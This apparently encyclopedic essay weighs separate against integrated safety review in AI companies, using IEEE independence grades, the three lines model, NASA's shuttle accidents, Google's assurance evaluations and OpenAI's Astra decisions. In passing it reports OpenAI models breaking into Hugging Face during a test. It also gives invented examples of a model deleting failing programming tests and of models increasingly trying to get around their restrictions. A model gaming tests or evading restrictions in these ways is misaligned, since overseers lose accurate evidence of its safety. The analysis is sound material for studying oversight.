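# Separate or integrated safety review in AI companies

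## What safety review is and what makes it independent

Safety review in an AI company means judging whether a model, or a step in building one, is safe enough to go ahead. Reviewers get much of their information about the model from the development team, the people who train it and turn it into a product, and they sometimes have to tell that team to delay its work. Companies can organise review in two basic ways. In separate review, the reviewers' managers, budget and pay do not depend on the development team. In integrated review, the reviewers work in the development organisation and report to its leaders. A company can also use both at once. Auditors, banks, airlines and space agencies have faced the same choice for much longer than AI companies, and much of the evidence comes from them.

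OpenAI's Astra model is an example of what a safety reviewer may have to decide about. In August 2026, OpenAI was preparing the model, and early tests could not rule out that it had reached the "Critical" level of hacking ability. OpenAI defines a model as Critical if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended real systems without human help, or if it can invent and carry out a new kind of attack when given only a broad goal.

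One decision was whether to continue training. Other OpenAI models had broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a test that summer. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reports that the company then paused reinforcement learning (training by reward) for two weeks on the latest models meant for release, and held the largest planned run for longer. Another decision concerned use inside the company. According to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026), OpenAI paused internal activities that fell short of stricter security requirements. OpenAI reported that on 18 August a significant number of Astra workloads were still on hold until engineers had moved them to environments that met the new requirements. A third decision was whether to release Astra. In *Path to Astra* (2026), dated 1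 September, OpenAI concluded that Astra met the Critical level and reported that it had restarted the large training run on 28 August. It judged its safeguards good enough for a launch in which only a small group of testers would at first get the most advanced hacking abilities.

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* sets out the same three decisions as a general rule. If the risk that remains after safeguards is acceptable, the company may approve a model for continued development, internal use and deployment. It records its reasons, drawing on recommendations from the Safety Advisory Group.

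Safety review requires judgment as well as test scores. Astra scored 100% on a public test of turning known flaws into working attacks, but OpenAI worried about contamination, meaning that the test material might have been in the model's training data. So its staff built a new test from 20 serious, more recent flaws. People had to recognize that the perfect score might overstate Astra's ability and decide how much the new test settled. OpenAI's posts use "we" for both the people who built Astra and the people who judged it. The dispute is about how separate those two groups should be.

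### Review and research

Safety research looks for ways to make models safer. It produces techniques or findings, and may take years. A safety review produces a verdict on one model or training run, usually by a set date. OpenAI (2025) described its own organisation as having a preparedness team that identified, forecast and measured dangerous capabilities, and separate safety and alignment research teams that worked on making models robust and getting them to follow human intent.

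Journalists and critics tend to call both safety research groups and safety review groups "the safety team", which confuses arguments about disbanded safety teams. Superalignment, which OpenAI closed in 2024, was a research project, whereas Preparedness assessed models. *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026) cites both a Financial Times report that OpenAI disbanded Preparedness in July 2026 and OpenAI's denial. A company that moves safety researchers into its engineering teams may lose some research or get more use out of it, while moving reviewers changes who is in a position to object.

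The line between review and other safety work blurs in practice. Preparedness also designed ways to contain the risks it found, and researchers supply much of the evidence reviewers rely on. For example, Korbak, Wang and Balesni, three employees whom OpenAI fired in the autumn of 2026, had worked on tests of alignment and on whether people can still monitor a model by reading its written reasoning, and two of them had taken part in the Hugging Face investigation. Yet when they protested against their dismissal in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, they addressed the company's Safety and Security Committee, its Safety Advisory Group and its Mission Advisory Council as the bodies responsible for oversight. About their own role, they claimed that people who work on safety see risks before anyone else does. As a rough test, a team does review if its "no" is supposed to count when the company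 decides about a training run or a launch, even if the team also does other work.

### Technical, managerial and financial independence

"Independent" is a vague word, but software engineers defined it long before AI companies needed a definition. The IEEE, a professional association of engineers, publishes Standard 1012 on verification and validation, the work of checking that software meets its requirements and does what its users need. The 2004 edition (IEEE, 2005) divides independence into three parts, and NASA's software handbook uses the same three. The IEEE has since issued a newer edition (IEEE, 2025).

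Technical independence means that the reviewers took no part in building the software, form their own understanding of the problem and the proposed solution, and use their own tests. If they must share a tool with the developers, they first check that it does not hide errors. The purpose is to catch subtle mistakes that people close to the work no longer notice. An AI safety reviewer who only reruns the developers' test scripts lacks this kind of independence, even if she reports directly to the board.

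Managerial independence means that the reviewers belong to an organisation separate from those that develop the software and manage the programme. They choose what to examine, which methods to use, what timetable to follow, and which problems to pursue. They report their findings to the developers and to management at the same time, without needing the developers' approval first.

Financial independence means that someone outside the development organisation controls the reviewers' budget. Otherwise a project that runs late can use up the money set aside for checking it. In an AI company the scarce resource is often computing power. OpenAI estimated that its new monitoring uses roughly 20% of the computing power needed to run the models it monitors, and a research manager who wants that computing power for other work may be reluctant to give it up.

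An organisation can have one kind of independence without another. The National Research Council's *An Assessment of Space Shuttle Flight Software Development Processes* (1993) describes a safety office at NASA's Johnson Space Center that reported to the centre's director, not to the Shuttle programme. This gave it managerial independence, but the Shuttle programme paid for part of its checking.

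IEEE names five common arrangements and grades each on all three dimensions.

| Form | Who does the checking | Technical | Managerial | Financial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classical | An organisation separate from the developer | Rigorous | Rigorous | Rigorous |
| Modified | A separate organisation that reports to the lead contractor for the whole system | Rigorous | Conditional | Rigorous |
| Integrated | A separate organisation that works side by side with the developers | Conditional | Rigorous | Rigorous |
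| Internal | The developer's own staff, preferably not those who built the software | Conditional | Conditional | Conditional |
| Embedded | The developer's own staff, who work alongside the development team and attend the same reviews | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal |

The grades are judgements, and others grade differently. IEEE gives the modified form the highest grade for financial independence because the checkers have their own budget, but the National Research Council points out that this money comes from the same organisation that funds the developers.

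The names are a trap for anyone coming from AI. IEEE's "integrated" checkers belong to an organisation with its own managers and money, and they merely work next to the developers. Integrated review in an AI company, where reviewers answer to the development leaders, corresponds to IEEE's embedded form. "Embedded" has a rival meaning too. An embedded outside evaluator is a person whom another organisation employs and who works inside the AI company with access to its systems. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that OpenAI has signed agreements for such work with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Depending on the task, their staff may get unfinished versions of models, source code, training data and conversations with the engineers. That comes nearest to IEEE's integrated form, provided the development team does not control the evaluators' money.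 (Goodfire's part is closer to research than to review: it will help analyse models during training, and the main audience for its work is OpenAI's own researchers.)

A company's own employees can provide only the forms of review near the bottom of the table. The National Research Council distinguishes the two lowest forms by reporting line, the chain of managers who set a reviewer's tasks, pay and promotion. An internal team reports to a different level of management from the developers, while an embedded team reports to the same level and relies on its members' diligence and integrity for any independence it has. A well-protected review unit inside an AI company, with its own budget, would be somewhat more independent than IEEE's internal form, but customers and regulators would still see it as the company checking itself.

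For software whose failure could kill people, IEEE says regulations generally require the classical form of independence, in which a separate organisation does the checking. OpenAI's framework covers risks of more than 50 deaths in a single incident. Applying IEEE's scheme to AI would put models that pose such risks in its top class of criticality or the one just below. IEEE suggests the classical or the modified form for those classes, so hardly any in-house arrangement would pass.

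There are reasons to hesitate before applying this standard to AI companies. Air Force officials told the National Research Council that findings took longer to reach developers when the checkers were further from daily work. OpenAI now expects its safety, security and research teams to pause a suspicious training activity if they cannot clear a top-priority alarm within 30 minutes, and an outside organisation would struggle to respond that fast. The standard also assumes a written specification of what the software should do. Nobody can write one for a general-purpose AI model, and OpenAI describes its own threshold decisions as a holistic judgement of all the available evidence. Without a specification to check against, reviewers may benefit more from knowing how the developers built the system than they would with flight software.

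### The three lines model

Banks and other large firms use the three lines model, which groups people by their role in handling risk. The first line manages the risk, the second advises and challenges the first, and the third consists of auditors who report to the board. In *Three lines of defense against risks from AI*, Schuett (2022) worked out which line each team in an AI company would belong to.

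Researchers and product developers form the first line and are responsible for managing the risks of what they build. Responsibility runs from the lead of a single project up to the chief technology officer or chief scientific officer. Schuett puts the risk management and the legal and compliance teams in the second line. They write policies, provide expertise and question how the developers handle risk, but they are still part of management. The third line is internal audit, the company's own unit for checking whether its risk controls work. It reports to the board, whose part-time members otherwise hear mostly what the executives choose to tell them. Outside auditors are not part of any of the three lines.

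OpenAI's safety bodies fit the scheme loosely. The Safety Advisory Group, whose recommendations inform approvals, does second-line work. The Safety and Security Committee is higher up. According to OpenAI, it spent 90 days examining the company's safety processes and then made recommendations to the full board.

An integrated reviewer belongs to the first line, and a separate one to the second or third. Technical safety teams are harder to place. Their members are often the only people in the company who can test a model for dangerous abilities, but Schuett observes that such teams rarely think of themselves as responsible for risk management, and on the whole he advises against giving them second-line duties. The mandate to challenge a model's builders therefore rests with lawyers and risk managers, who may not understand the model, rather than with the safety engineers who do.

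In a 2015 survey of more than 14,000 internal auditors, 75% said their organisation followed the three lines model. But Schuett found no high-quality study of whether it reduces risk. Randomised trials of company structure are hard to run, and firms apply the model in such different ways that comparing them is hard. Schuett counts the model's failure to prevent past scandals as weak evidence against it and its popularity as weak evidence for it, which seems fair. The model is useful for describing where a reviewer sits in a company, but it doesn't prove that the position helps.

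### Capture, conformity pressure and project context

Critics of the model have many complaints about how the people in it interact, which suggest the pressures that any arrangement has to manage.

Capture happens when reviewers gradually adopt the interests of the people they review. Some of the critics Schuett cites argue that risk staff who are too close to profit-seeking colleagues can come to share their appetite for risk. For example, a reviewer who has spent two years in launch meetings may come to think her job is to prevent missed launch dates.

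Conformity pressure is the pull to agree with one's group, even without threats or rewards. It can act within a single meeting and without changing a person's private opinion. IEEE warns that peer pressure may affect how aggressively an internal team tests, and the National Research Council worries that embedded checkers will unconsciously approve a group's faulty decision. For example, if nine engineers dismiss an odd test result as noise, a reviewer who doubts that explanation may still go along with it.

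Project context is a reason to keep reviewers close to the builders. It is knowledge of how a model was built, what the builders tried and what worried them, and much of it is never written down. For example, an engineer may remember that her team dropped a test after an early version of the model behaved strangely on it, though no document mentions the test. IEEE counts access to staff who know the system as the benefit of internal checking. Schuett lists missing context among the weaknesses of outside audits, and relays a warning that second-line staff may not realise they see only what the first line shows them. OpenAI's promise to let outside evaluators talk to its engineers is an attempt to share some of this knowledge. It is hard to say how much the evaluators will learn, since they have to know what to ask.

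### See, say, stop

A review prevents harm only if the reviewer notices the problem (see), reports it (say), and the report changes the decision (stop). If any of these fails, the other two are wasted. So the chance that a review stops a given serious problem is a product:

P(problem stopped) = P(see) × P(say, once seen) × P(stop, once seen and said)

Knowing a project's context mostly makes a reviewer more likely to notice a problem, while pressure to conform mostly makes them less likely to report it. Capture can make both noticing and reporting less likely, because a reviewer who has adopted the builders' outlook may no longer recognise a problem as one.

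Some invented numbers show how the first two factors trade off. Suppose an integrated reviewer sees 80% of the serious problems in a model and reports 60% of those, so she reports 0.80 × 0.60 = 48% of all the serious problems. A separate reviewer, who knows less but speaks more freely, sees 50% and reports 90% of those. He reports 0.50 × 0.90 = 45%, slightly less than the integrated reviewer. The last two rows of the table each change one figure by five percentage points.

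| Invented case | Sees | Reports, of those seen | Brings up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated reviewer | 80% | 60% | 48% |
| Separate reviewer | 50% | 90% | 45% |
| Integrated reviewer, a little less candid | 80% | 55% | 44% |
| Separate reviewer, a little better informed | 55% | 90% | 49.5% |

Either change puts the separate reviewer ahead. The two reviewers tie if the integrated reviewer's reporting rate falls to 56.25%, or if the separate reviewer's seeing rate rises to about 53.3%. More generally, separation wins when it raises the reporting rate by a larger factor than it lowers the seeing rate. In the starting example, it raises the reporting rate by a factor of 1.5 (from 60% to 90%) and lowers the seeing rate by a factor of 1.6 (from 80% to 50%), so it narrowly loses.

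Both sides can accept that separate reviewers know less about the work they review and that integrated reviewers are less candid about it. They will still disagree about how large each effect is, which makes the dispute hard to settle by argument alone.

This calculation can make review look more effective than it is. It treats all serious problems alike, but those that would delay a launch longest are probably the hardest to report, so the average reporting rate may be too high for the problems that matter most. It ignores timing, although a finding that arrives after the launch is worth little. It also ignores false alarms, so a reviewer who objected to everything would have a perfect reporting rate, even though people would soon stop listening. A company that employs both kinds of reviewer needs a different calculation, because the result then depends on whether the two miss the same problems.

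The third factor is how often managers act on a reviewer's warnings. The integrated reviewer's lead of 48 to 45 holds if they act on both reviewers' warnings equally often, but it disappears if they act on the separate reviewer's warnings 7% more often in relative terms.

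## The case for separate review

People who favour separate review believe that a reviewer who works for the development team will notice and report too little, even if she is competent and honest. They would consider the figures for the invented integrated reviewer above, who sees 80% of the serious problems and reports 60% of those, too optimistic. They give four reasons: direct incentives, unconscious bias, conformity and the contamination of tests.

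Suppose a company plans to launch a model on 1 June. In early May, Ana, a reviewer in the development organisation, tests whether the model will help people make dangerous pathogens. Her manager is responsible for the launch.

### Direct incentives

Suppose Ana tests a model for safety, and her manager gets a bonus if it launches on time. She finds that the model sometimes gives useful instructions for causing harm, and she wants four more weeks to find out how often. Her manager would have to ask for the delay and take the blame for it. Without telling her to hide anything, he can ask her to test only the version with its safety filters on, describe her finding as preliminary, or move the extra tests to after the launch. She knows he will also write her performance review in December, so she may not ask for more time on the next model.

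Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, describe a structural conflict of interest. AI companies compete on capability, speed and market position while also deciding whether their own systems are too risky to release. Safety teams then come under pressure to narrow the scope of their work or sign off early, which limits what they see and report. Brundage and colleagues argue for auditors from outside the company. Advocates of separate review inside a company agree about the conflict of interest but propose a milder remedy.

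A strict safety policy can make the conflict worse. Schuett (2023) points out in *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function* that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had all published frameworks that committed them to pause if their safeguards were inadequate. A pause would be extremely costly, so the people involved have a strong incentive to conclude that the safeguards are adequate. They may also complete each step the framework requires without asking whether the safeguards work.

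If Ana reported to a separate review unit, her manager would lose nothing by asking for the delay. He might benefit if the company rewarded reviewers for finding problems, though such rewards could lead to false alarms.

### Unconscious bias

Suppose nobody pressures Ana and she sincerely wants the right answer. She still has to decide what counts as dangerous help. She asks the model 200 questions. It clearly gives dangerous help in 8 answers and clearly doesn't in 152, and the other 40 could go either way. The company has decided that 20 failures are enough to block a launch.

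If Ana counts 20 of the 40 unclear answers as failures, she gets 8 + 20 = 28, and the launch does not go ahead. If she is more lenient and counts only 10, she gets 8 + 10 = 18, and it does. A colleague who checked her work might find no judgement that was plainly wrong.

Ana might favour the model because she is on the side of the people who built it and knows how hard they worked on the safeguards. She may look for an innocent explanation for a bad result, such as a badly worded question, but accept a good result without looking for other explanations. Schuett observes that the people who develop a model often run its evaluations too, and that they may play down worrying results "consciously or not".

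This is harder to fix than direct pressure. Ana can't correct for a bias she doesn't know she has, and a whistleblower hotline doesn't help because she has nothing to report. Advocates of separation would give the 40 unclear answers to someone with no stake in the team's work. Researchers have run experiments and field studies on auditors and other reviewers to find out how much a change like this affects the result.

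### Conformity and the acceptance of warning signs

In late May, twelve people meet to decide whether the model is ready to launch. Ana is uneasy about her results, but the others say one after another that they are ready. She starts to think she is overreacting and keeps quiet. Two of the others also have doubts and keep quiet for the same reason.

In *Victims of Groupthink* (1972), the psychologist Irving Janis argued that members of a close-knit group can want agreement so much that they stop weighing the alternatives properly, which he called groupthink. They keep their doubts to themselves, explain away warnings together, take silence for consent and put pressure on anyone who objects. One of his main cases was the Kennedy administration's decision to back the Bay of Pigs invasion of Cuba in 1961. Arthur Schlesinger, a historian who advised Kennedy, opposed the plan in writing but said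 little in the meetings about it, and later reproached himself for that.

Brundage and colleagues cite groupthink, which can make failure "unthinkable or at least unspeakable", as a reason to bring in outside auditors. Janis's evidence for groupthink is weaker than his fame suggests. He worked backwards from decisions whose outcomes he already knew, and later laboratory studies supported only parts of his theory. But the worry about Ana's meeting doesn't depend on the whole theory being true.

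The sociologist Diane Vaughan described a slower process in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996). Rubber rings sealed the joints of the space shuttle's booster rockets. After a flight in 1981, engineers found that hot gas had eroded one of the rings, which the design did not allow for. The shuttle had returned safely, and after studying the damage they concluded that the ring still had enough margin. When erosion appeared again, it was within their experience. As the damage got worse over the next few years, the engineers and managers kept accepting more of it. Vaughan called this the normalisation of deviance.

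On 27 January 1986, engineers at Morton Thiokol, the company that built the boosters, argued against launching Challenger in unusually cold weather. Managers overruled them, and the next day the shuttle broke apart, killing its crew of seven. In Vaughan's account, the managers mostly followed the rules and believed that the booster joints were an acceptable risk. She rejected the popular explanation that they knowingly gambled with the astronauts' lives to keep to the schedule.

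The same thing could happen over a series of AI models. Suppose the first model tries to get around its restrictions in 1% of tests, and reviewers accept each new model if its rate is at most 1.5 times the previous model's. After five more models, the rate could be 1% × 1.5⁵, or about 7.6%, although no single increase looked alarming. If the company had set a fixed limit of 3%, the reviewers would have stopped the third of those five models, at about 3.4%.

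Companies use both kinds of comparison. Google DeepMind's model card *Gemini 3.7 Flash* (2026), a short public document about the model and its test results, gives most of its automated content-safety results as changes from Gemini 3.6 Flash. An automated measure of text safety, on which lower is better, rose by 1.17 percentage points. Google DeepMind checked the flagged answers by hand and found that nearly all were false alarms or not egregious. For child safety, the model had to meet fixed launch thresholds. Only fixed thresholds would reveal a gradual decline in standards, though none of these results shows that Google's have slipped.

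Advocates of separation can also point to how NASA organised its safety staff before the Challenger accident. The presidential commission that investigated the accident found that at the Marshall Space Flight Center, which managed the boosters, the safety office reported to the director who oversaw hardware development. Nobody invited the safety staff to the conference call the night before the launch.

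### Contaminated tests

Suppose instead that Ana counts 28 failures and the company postpones the launch. The developers reasonably ask her for the 28 conversations so that they can fix the problem. They train the model on those conversations and others like them. Ana runs her test again and finds only 2 failures. Then she writes 200 new questions on the same subjects and finds 24 failures, which is still over the limit of 20, because the model mostly learned to pass her original test.

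The test no longer measures what it was meant to, even though nobody has cheated. This is an instance of Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being a good one once people aim at it. Contamination can also happen by accident, as OpenAI feared when Astra got its perfect score. Because the developers already have Ana's questions, she may get a reassuring result even if she reads every answer without bias and reports everything she finds.

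Google tried to deal with this by separating development evaluations, which help developers improve a model, from assurance evaluations, which inform governance and review. *Gemini* (2023), the technical report on the first Gemini models, says that a group outside the model development team runs the assurance evaluations, usually at the end of a training run or another milestone. The group keeps the test data strictly away from training and gives the developers only high-level insights. *Holistic Safety and Responsibility Evaluations of Advanced AI Models* (Weidinger, Barnhart and colleagues, 2024) says the design specifically targets contamination and Goodhart's law.

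According to *Gemini 2.5*, a later Google technical report, the results go to the company's Responsibility and Safety Council, a panel of senior experts, as part of the release review. The baseline tests cover content policies, unfair bias and risks specific to images, audio or video. Google found, for example, that the models broke content policies relatively often when they answered questions about images. Developers can learn from such a finding where to look for problems without seeing any test questions.

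This arrangement has drawbacks. Developers find it harder to fix a fault if they can't see the conversation in which it occurred. If they get a summary after every round, they can still gradually adapt to the test. Google updates its test sets as risks change, which should slow this adaptation, but it concedes that the updates make strict comparisons between model families difficult.

Google's public descriptions have changed since then. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Model Card* (2025) omits "assurance evaluations" from its list of evaluation types. It lists red teaming (deliberate attempts to make the model misbehave) by specialist teams outside the development team, and ethics and safety reviews before release. Developers still get only high-level red-team findings, but the card doesn't mention held-out test sets. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.6 Flash* card (July 2026) places the red teamers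 in Google's Trust & Safety organisation, and its *Gemini 3.8 Flash* card (September 2026) also places them outside the development team. Google still describes assurance evaluations in its guidance for outside developers, so the company may have changed its wording more than its practice.

People outside Google have had to take much of this on trust. Fortune (2025) reported that Google said it had run assurance evaluations of Gemini 2.5 Pro before releasing it, but the company had not yet published its safety report. The technical report that followed describes the baseline assurance results mostly in words, while it gives figures for several development tests. Readers therefore can't compare the two sets of scores, and that comparison would be the best way to find out whether developers had tuned the model to the tests they could see.

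### Protecting a separate reviewer

Ana could move to another department and still be easy to ignore. Banks have dealt with a similar problem, because they use mathematical models to decide whom to lend to and to estimate how much they might lose. In 2011, the US bank regulators the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency issued guidance on the risk that such models are wrong or misused. They asked banks for "effective challenge", meaning that objective, well-informed people examine a model critically, identify its limitations and get the bank to make changes.

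In their guidance to banks, the regulators wrote that effective challenge depends on incentives, competence and influence. In an AI company, good incentives would encourage a reviewer to report a problem, competence would help her see it, and influence would help her stop the release. Separation from the developers mainly improves her incentives. The regulators treated independence as a means to an end, and told banks to judge it by the reviewers' actions and their results. By that standard, a review unit that reports to the board but has never changed a launch plan would need to show that it is effective.

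Schuett proposes another layer of review by internal auditors, who would check Ana's work as well as the developers'. They could ask whether the company had left out tests that its rivals run. They could also sit in on discussions of test results and question interpretations that looked biased. They could attend meetings, interview staff and read internal documents to find out whether the company follows its own safety framework. They would then tell the board how far it could trust management's risk reports.

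Internal auditors could also receive complaints. Schuett imagines an engineer who thinks a model shows early signs of seeking power. The research lead wants to release it anyway and threatens to fire her. Internal auditors could take her concern to the board without going through the research lead. Because the auditors work for the company, she could give them sensitive details that would be dangerous to publish.

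Some evidence suggests that internal audit works in other industries. Schuett cites studies that associate it with better financial performance, stronger internal controls and better fraud prevention. But well-run firms may be more likely to have good auditors, and a dangerous model has little in common with accounting fraud. As far as Schuett could tell from public information, none of the leading AI companies had an internal audit function when he wrote, so nobody could study how one performed there.

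Schuett concedes three limits. First, audits can delay releases. OpenAI spent six months on safety work before it released GPT-4, and Schuett thinks auditors would probably have found flaws in its methods and might have delayed the launch by further weeks or months. He adds that companies may benefit from such delays, since Alphabet lost $100 billion in market value after its chatbot Bard made mistakes in a public demonstration. Second, senior managers often find informal ways to influence auditors who are formally independent. Third, the benefits depend on the people involved, and few candidates understand both AI and auditing.

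Schuett doesn't think these limits outweigh the benefits, and he wants companies to use outside auditors and red teams as well. Capture seems the most serious of the three, because the board can at least see friction and a shortage of skilled people. If management has captured the auditors, the board gets false reassurance and may be worse off than with no auditors at all.

*What AI Labs Can Learn From Independent Agencies About Self-Regulation* (Caputo, 2024) discusses protection against capture, using the US Federal Reserve as a model. The Fed sets interest rates, and a president who controlled it directly might use it to stimulate the economy before every election. To prevent this, the Fed's leaders serve staggered 14-year terms, the president can remove them only for cause, and the Fed funds itself with interest on government securities.

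Caputo compared this with OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group as it stood in October 2024. The chief executive appointed the members after consulting the board, membership rotated every year, and nothing protected members from removal. If the preparedness team reported a risk and the group disagreed, the group could recommend doing nothing. So the board, which was supposed to be able to overrule the chief executive, depended for its information on people he had chosen.

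Caputo proposed that the board should ratify appointments, that members should be protected from removal, and that the company should set aside money for the safety bodies, so that their funding did not depend on its continued growth. He wanted safety staff to be able to oppose the chief executive without risking their livelihoods. He suggested that Anthropic and Google DeepMind could set up similar bodies.

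Caputo admitted that this would slow decisions down and take resources from useful products. US courts had been turning against independent agencies for much the same reasons. He answered that the argument for insulation is stronger in an AI company, because its profit motive can conflict with the public good, whereas the president at least serves the public. That's a fair point, but the analogy is imperfect. The Federal Reserve is protected by laws that Congress writes and a president can't repeal alone, but an AI company could rewrite the protections in its own policies unless a contract or a regulator prevented it. Caputo thought that some outside regulation would still be necessary.

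### What a separate reporting line leaves in place

If the company accepts all this and moves Ana to a review unit with its own budget, she will still have the same employer as the developers, the same kind of shares and many of the same friends.

| Mechanism | What changes for Ana | What stays the same |
|---|---|---|
| Direct incentives | The launch manager no longer sets her pay or tasks | She owns shares, and the chief executive still wants a launch |
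| Unconscious bias | She no longer judges her own team's work | She still wants her company to do well |
| Conformity | She no longer spends her days with the developers | She has friends among them and reads their reports |
| Contamination | The developers can't order her to hand over her test | Questions can leak, and repeated feedback still helps developers adapt |

Separation works best against direct pressure from the launch manager, but it doesn't remove the financial pressure on reviewers who own company shares. If Ana holds shares worth $2 million and a delay would lower their value by 3%, an objection that delays the launch would cost her $60,000, whoever her manager is. The company could pay reviewers in cash, or in shares whose value they lock in before the review starts. Caputo's separate fund would secure Ana's salary, but it wouldn't protect her from losses on shares she already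 owns.

If the review unit and the development team both report to the chief executive, the conflict only moves up a level, to someone who may care even more about the launch. Schuett and Caputo both want a line to the board for this reason. The board has its own interest in the company's value, but it is less closely tied to any single launch date.

Unconscious bias probably shrinks but doesn't disappear. Ana no longer has months of her team's work to defend, but she may well believe that her company is more careful than its rivals and that the world is safer if it stays ahead. That belief could lead her to judge the same 40 unclear answers in favour of a launch.

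Distance gives less protection against the slow acceptance of warning signs than one might hope. In Vaughan's account, the shuttle engineers' judgement about the joints went up through several levels of formal review before each flight. The reviewers at the higher levels were further from the work, but they mostly saw summaries that already described the risk as acceptable. A separate reviewer has to see the raw results, and has to compare them with a limit that someone set in advance. Otherwise she inherits the developers' idea of what is normal. (NASA tried stronger separation after it lost a second shuttle, Columbia, in 2003.)

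Contamination depends more on whether developers can see the test questions than on whom the reviewer reports to. Integrated reviewers can keep their questions secret, and separation doesn't stop a reviewer from sharing them with developers as a favour. The reporting line matters mainly when the head of development demands the questions and the reviewer has to refuse.

Google is testing a technical way to make that refusal unnecessary. *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026) describes a pilot in which outside organisations test a Gemini Flash Lite model inside a secure computing environment. Google can't see the test questions, and the evaluators can't see the model's weights, the numbers that make it work. The partners include the Singapore AI Safety Institute and AVERI, a nonprofit that promotes AI auditing. This could keep the questions secret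 even if the evaluators and Google's staff were friends. It would not stop a reviewer from playing down the results or a manager from launching the model despite them.

Only reviewers from outside the company don't share an employer with the people whose work they review, and even they may depend on the company's money. Brundage and colleagues therefore want outside auditors to disclose their financial ties, to work on standard terms so that companies can't shop around for a lenient auditor, and to wait before moving between auditing and the AI industry.

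## The case for integrated review

People who favour integrated review think that a reviewer who works apart from the developers will hear about problems late, understand them poorly and struggle to change anyone's mind. They can accept that Ana's manager puts some pressure on her, but they worry more about Ben, a reviewer in a separate unit who can speak freely about a model but doesn't know where to look for problems.

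### Early warnings and unwritten knowledge

Suppose the developers choose the training data for a new model in January. Ana, who is at the meeting, notices that it includes several thousand laboratory protocols for growing dangerous viruses, and two engineers spend a week removing them. If she had missed the meeting, Ben would have first seen the model in May, after training, and found that it knew the protocols. The company could then retrain the model, which would take three months instead of a week, or teach it to refuse questions about viruses and hope that nobody got round the refusals.

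In the earlier calculation, the invented reviewers Ana (integrated) and Ben (separate) reported 48% and 45% of all serious problems. Suppose managers fix 90% of the problems they hear about early and 30% of those they hear about late. If Ana reports two thirds of her 48% early, the company fixes 32% × 0.9 + 16% × 0.3 = 33.6% of all serious problems. If Ben reports all of his 45% late, it fixes 45% × 0.3 = 13.5%. Ana's lead is 3 percentage points in problems reported, but about 20 in problems fixed.

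Software engineers have long believed that late corrections cost more. In *Software Engineering Economics* (1981), Barry Boehm estimated that a mistake in the requirements could cost up to 100 times more to fix once a large system was in use. But Menzies and colleagues (2017) found no consistent sign in 171 software projects that older problems took longer to resolve. The cost of training is a better argument for integrated review, because few companies would repeat an expensive run that took months just to fix one flaw.

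Ana also learns things that nobody writes down. In March, the model starts passing programming tests by deleting the ones it fails. The engineers block the trick in an afternoon and move on. Ana hears about it at lunch, wonders whether the model has found other ways to cheat, and writes a test to find out. Ben gets the finished model and a summary of its high programming scores, so he doesn't learn about the deleted tests.

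Ana hears the story partly because the engineers think of her as a colleague. They might be more careful around Ben, since a casual remark to him could end up in a report to the board.

In *An embedded ethics approach for AI development* (2020), McLennan and colleagues made a similar proposal for ethics. They suggested placing ethicists in development teams to help developers notice and deal with ethical problems as they work. For example, if a team is building a program to recognise skin cancer in photographs, an ethicist who joins at the start can ask whether the photographs include enough people with dark skin while the team is still collecting them. A committee that sees only the finished program would have to send the team back for more photographs or warn doctors about the gap.

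McLennan and colleagues proposed a way to help developers, which is different from deciding whether a program is good enough to use. An embedded ethicist who had to make that decision would face the same pressures as Ana.

### Safety as the builders' job

In May 2024, the policy writer Dean Ball's article *On AI Alignment and 'Superalignment'*, published in Hyperdimensional, defended OpenAI's decision to close its Superalignment team. He argued that a company doing high-stakes engineering is generally safer if it doesn't rely only on a separate safety team. Such a team easily turns into an internal watchdog, and its members and the engineers start to see each other as opponents. Engineers and managers may then discount warnings that deserve attention. For example, an engineer who has seen a safety reviewer object to six launches may not read the seventh objection very carefully.

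Ball quotes Sidney Dekker, a safety scientist who thinks that growing safety bureaucracies become preoccupied with counting violations and incidents. Dekker complains that safety stops being an ethical responsibility of the people who do the work and becomes "a bureaucratic accountability to non-operational people". In *The bureaucratization of safety* (2014), he credits bureaucracy with reducing harm and making work more predictable, but argues that its returns diminish, that people start to game the numbers, and that it doesn't help an organisation foresee the unexpected. In an AI company, reviewers might track how many of 500 dangerous requests a model refuses. Developers would then work on raising that number, and before a launch they would ask whether the reviewers had signed off instead of whether the model was safe.

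The Deepwater Horizon oil rig, one of Ball's examples, fits this criticism well. In 2010, a blowout there killed eleven people on the same day that executives were visiting, partly to congratulate the crew on seven years without an injury that caused anyone to miss a day of work. The company had counted slips and falls carefully, but those counts were a poor guide to the risk of an explosion.

Ball's space shuttle examples fit badly. He writes that safety teams raised concerns before the Challenger and Columbia accidents, and that others ignored them partly because NASA treated safety as a separate box to tick. But the Challenger warning came from the booster company's engineers, not from NASA's safety staff. Investigators of both accidents recommended a more independent safety organisation. (Ball does note that all the disasters he mentions had complex causes.)

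A better argument for integrated review is that builders may take less care when they know someone else will check their work. Suppose engineers working without a reviewer catch 95% of serious problems. With a reviewer, they relax and catch 80%, and the reviewer finds half of what they miss. Together they catch 80% + 20% × 0.5 = 90%, which is less than the engineers caught alone. The reviewer would have to find three quarters of the missed problems to get back to 95%. The political scientist Scott Sagan has warned of this effect in nuclear security and called it social shirking. Nobody seems to have measured it in an AI company, and it could well be small.

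Ball also doubts that anyone can cleanly separate safety work from capability work. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's ratings of its answers, began as a safety technique and became one of the main reasons ChatGPT was useful to ordinary people. He points out that OpenAI has no "Supercapabilities" team, because making AI smarter is part of the whole company's purpose, and he thinks safety should have the same status.

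A reader objected in a comment on the essay that Superalignment was a research project and had never been a watchdog. Ball had partly conceded this in the essay, admitting that Dekker's distinction between operational and non-operational people didn't quite fit a research team. He also wrote that some centralised safety oversight is essential. So his argument is mostly about who should do safety work, and he leaves room for a separate group to judge the result.

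### OpenAI's reorganisations

OpenAI has closed or rearranged several safety groups since 2024. These groups had different jobs, and only some of them reviewed models, though critics tend to describe the changes as one long retreat from safety.

| Date | Group | Its work | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2024 | Superalignment | Research on controlling very capable AI | OpenAI dissolved it |
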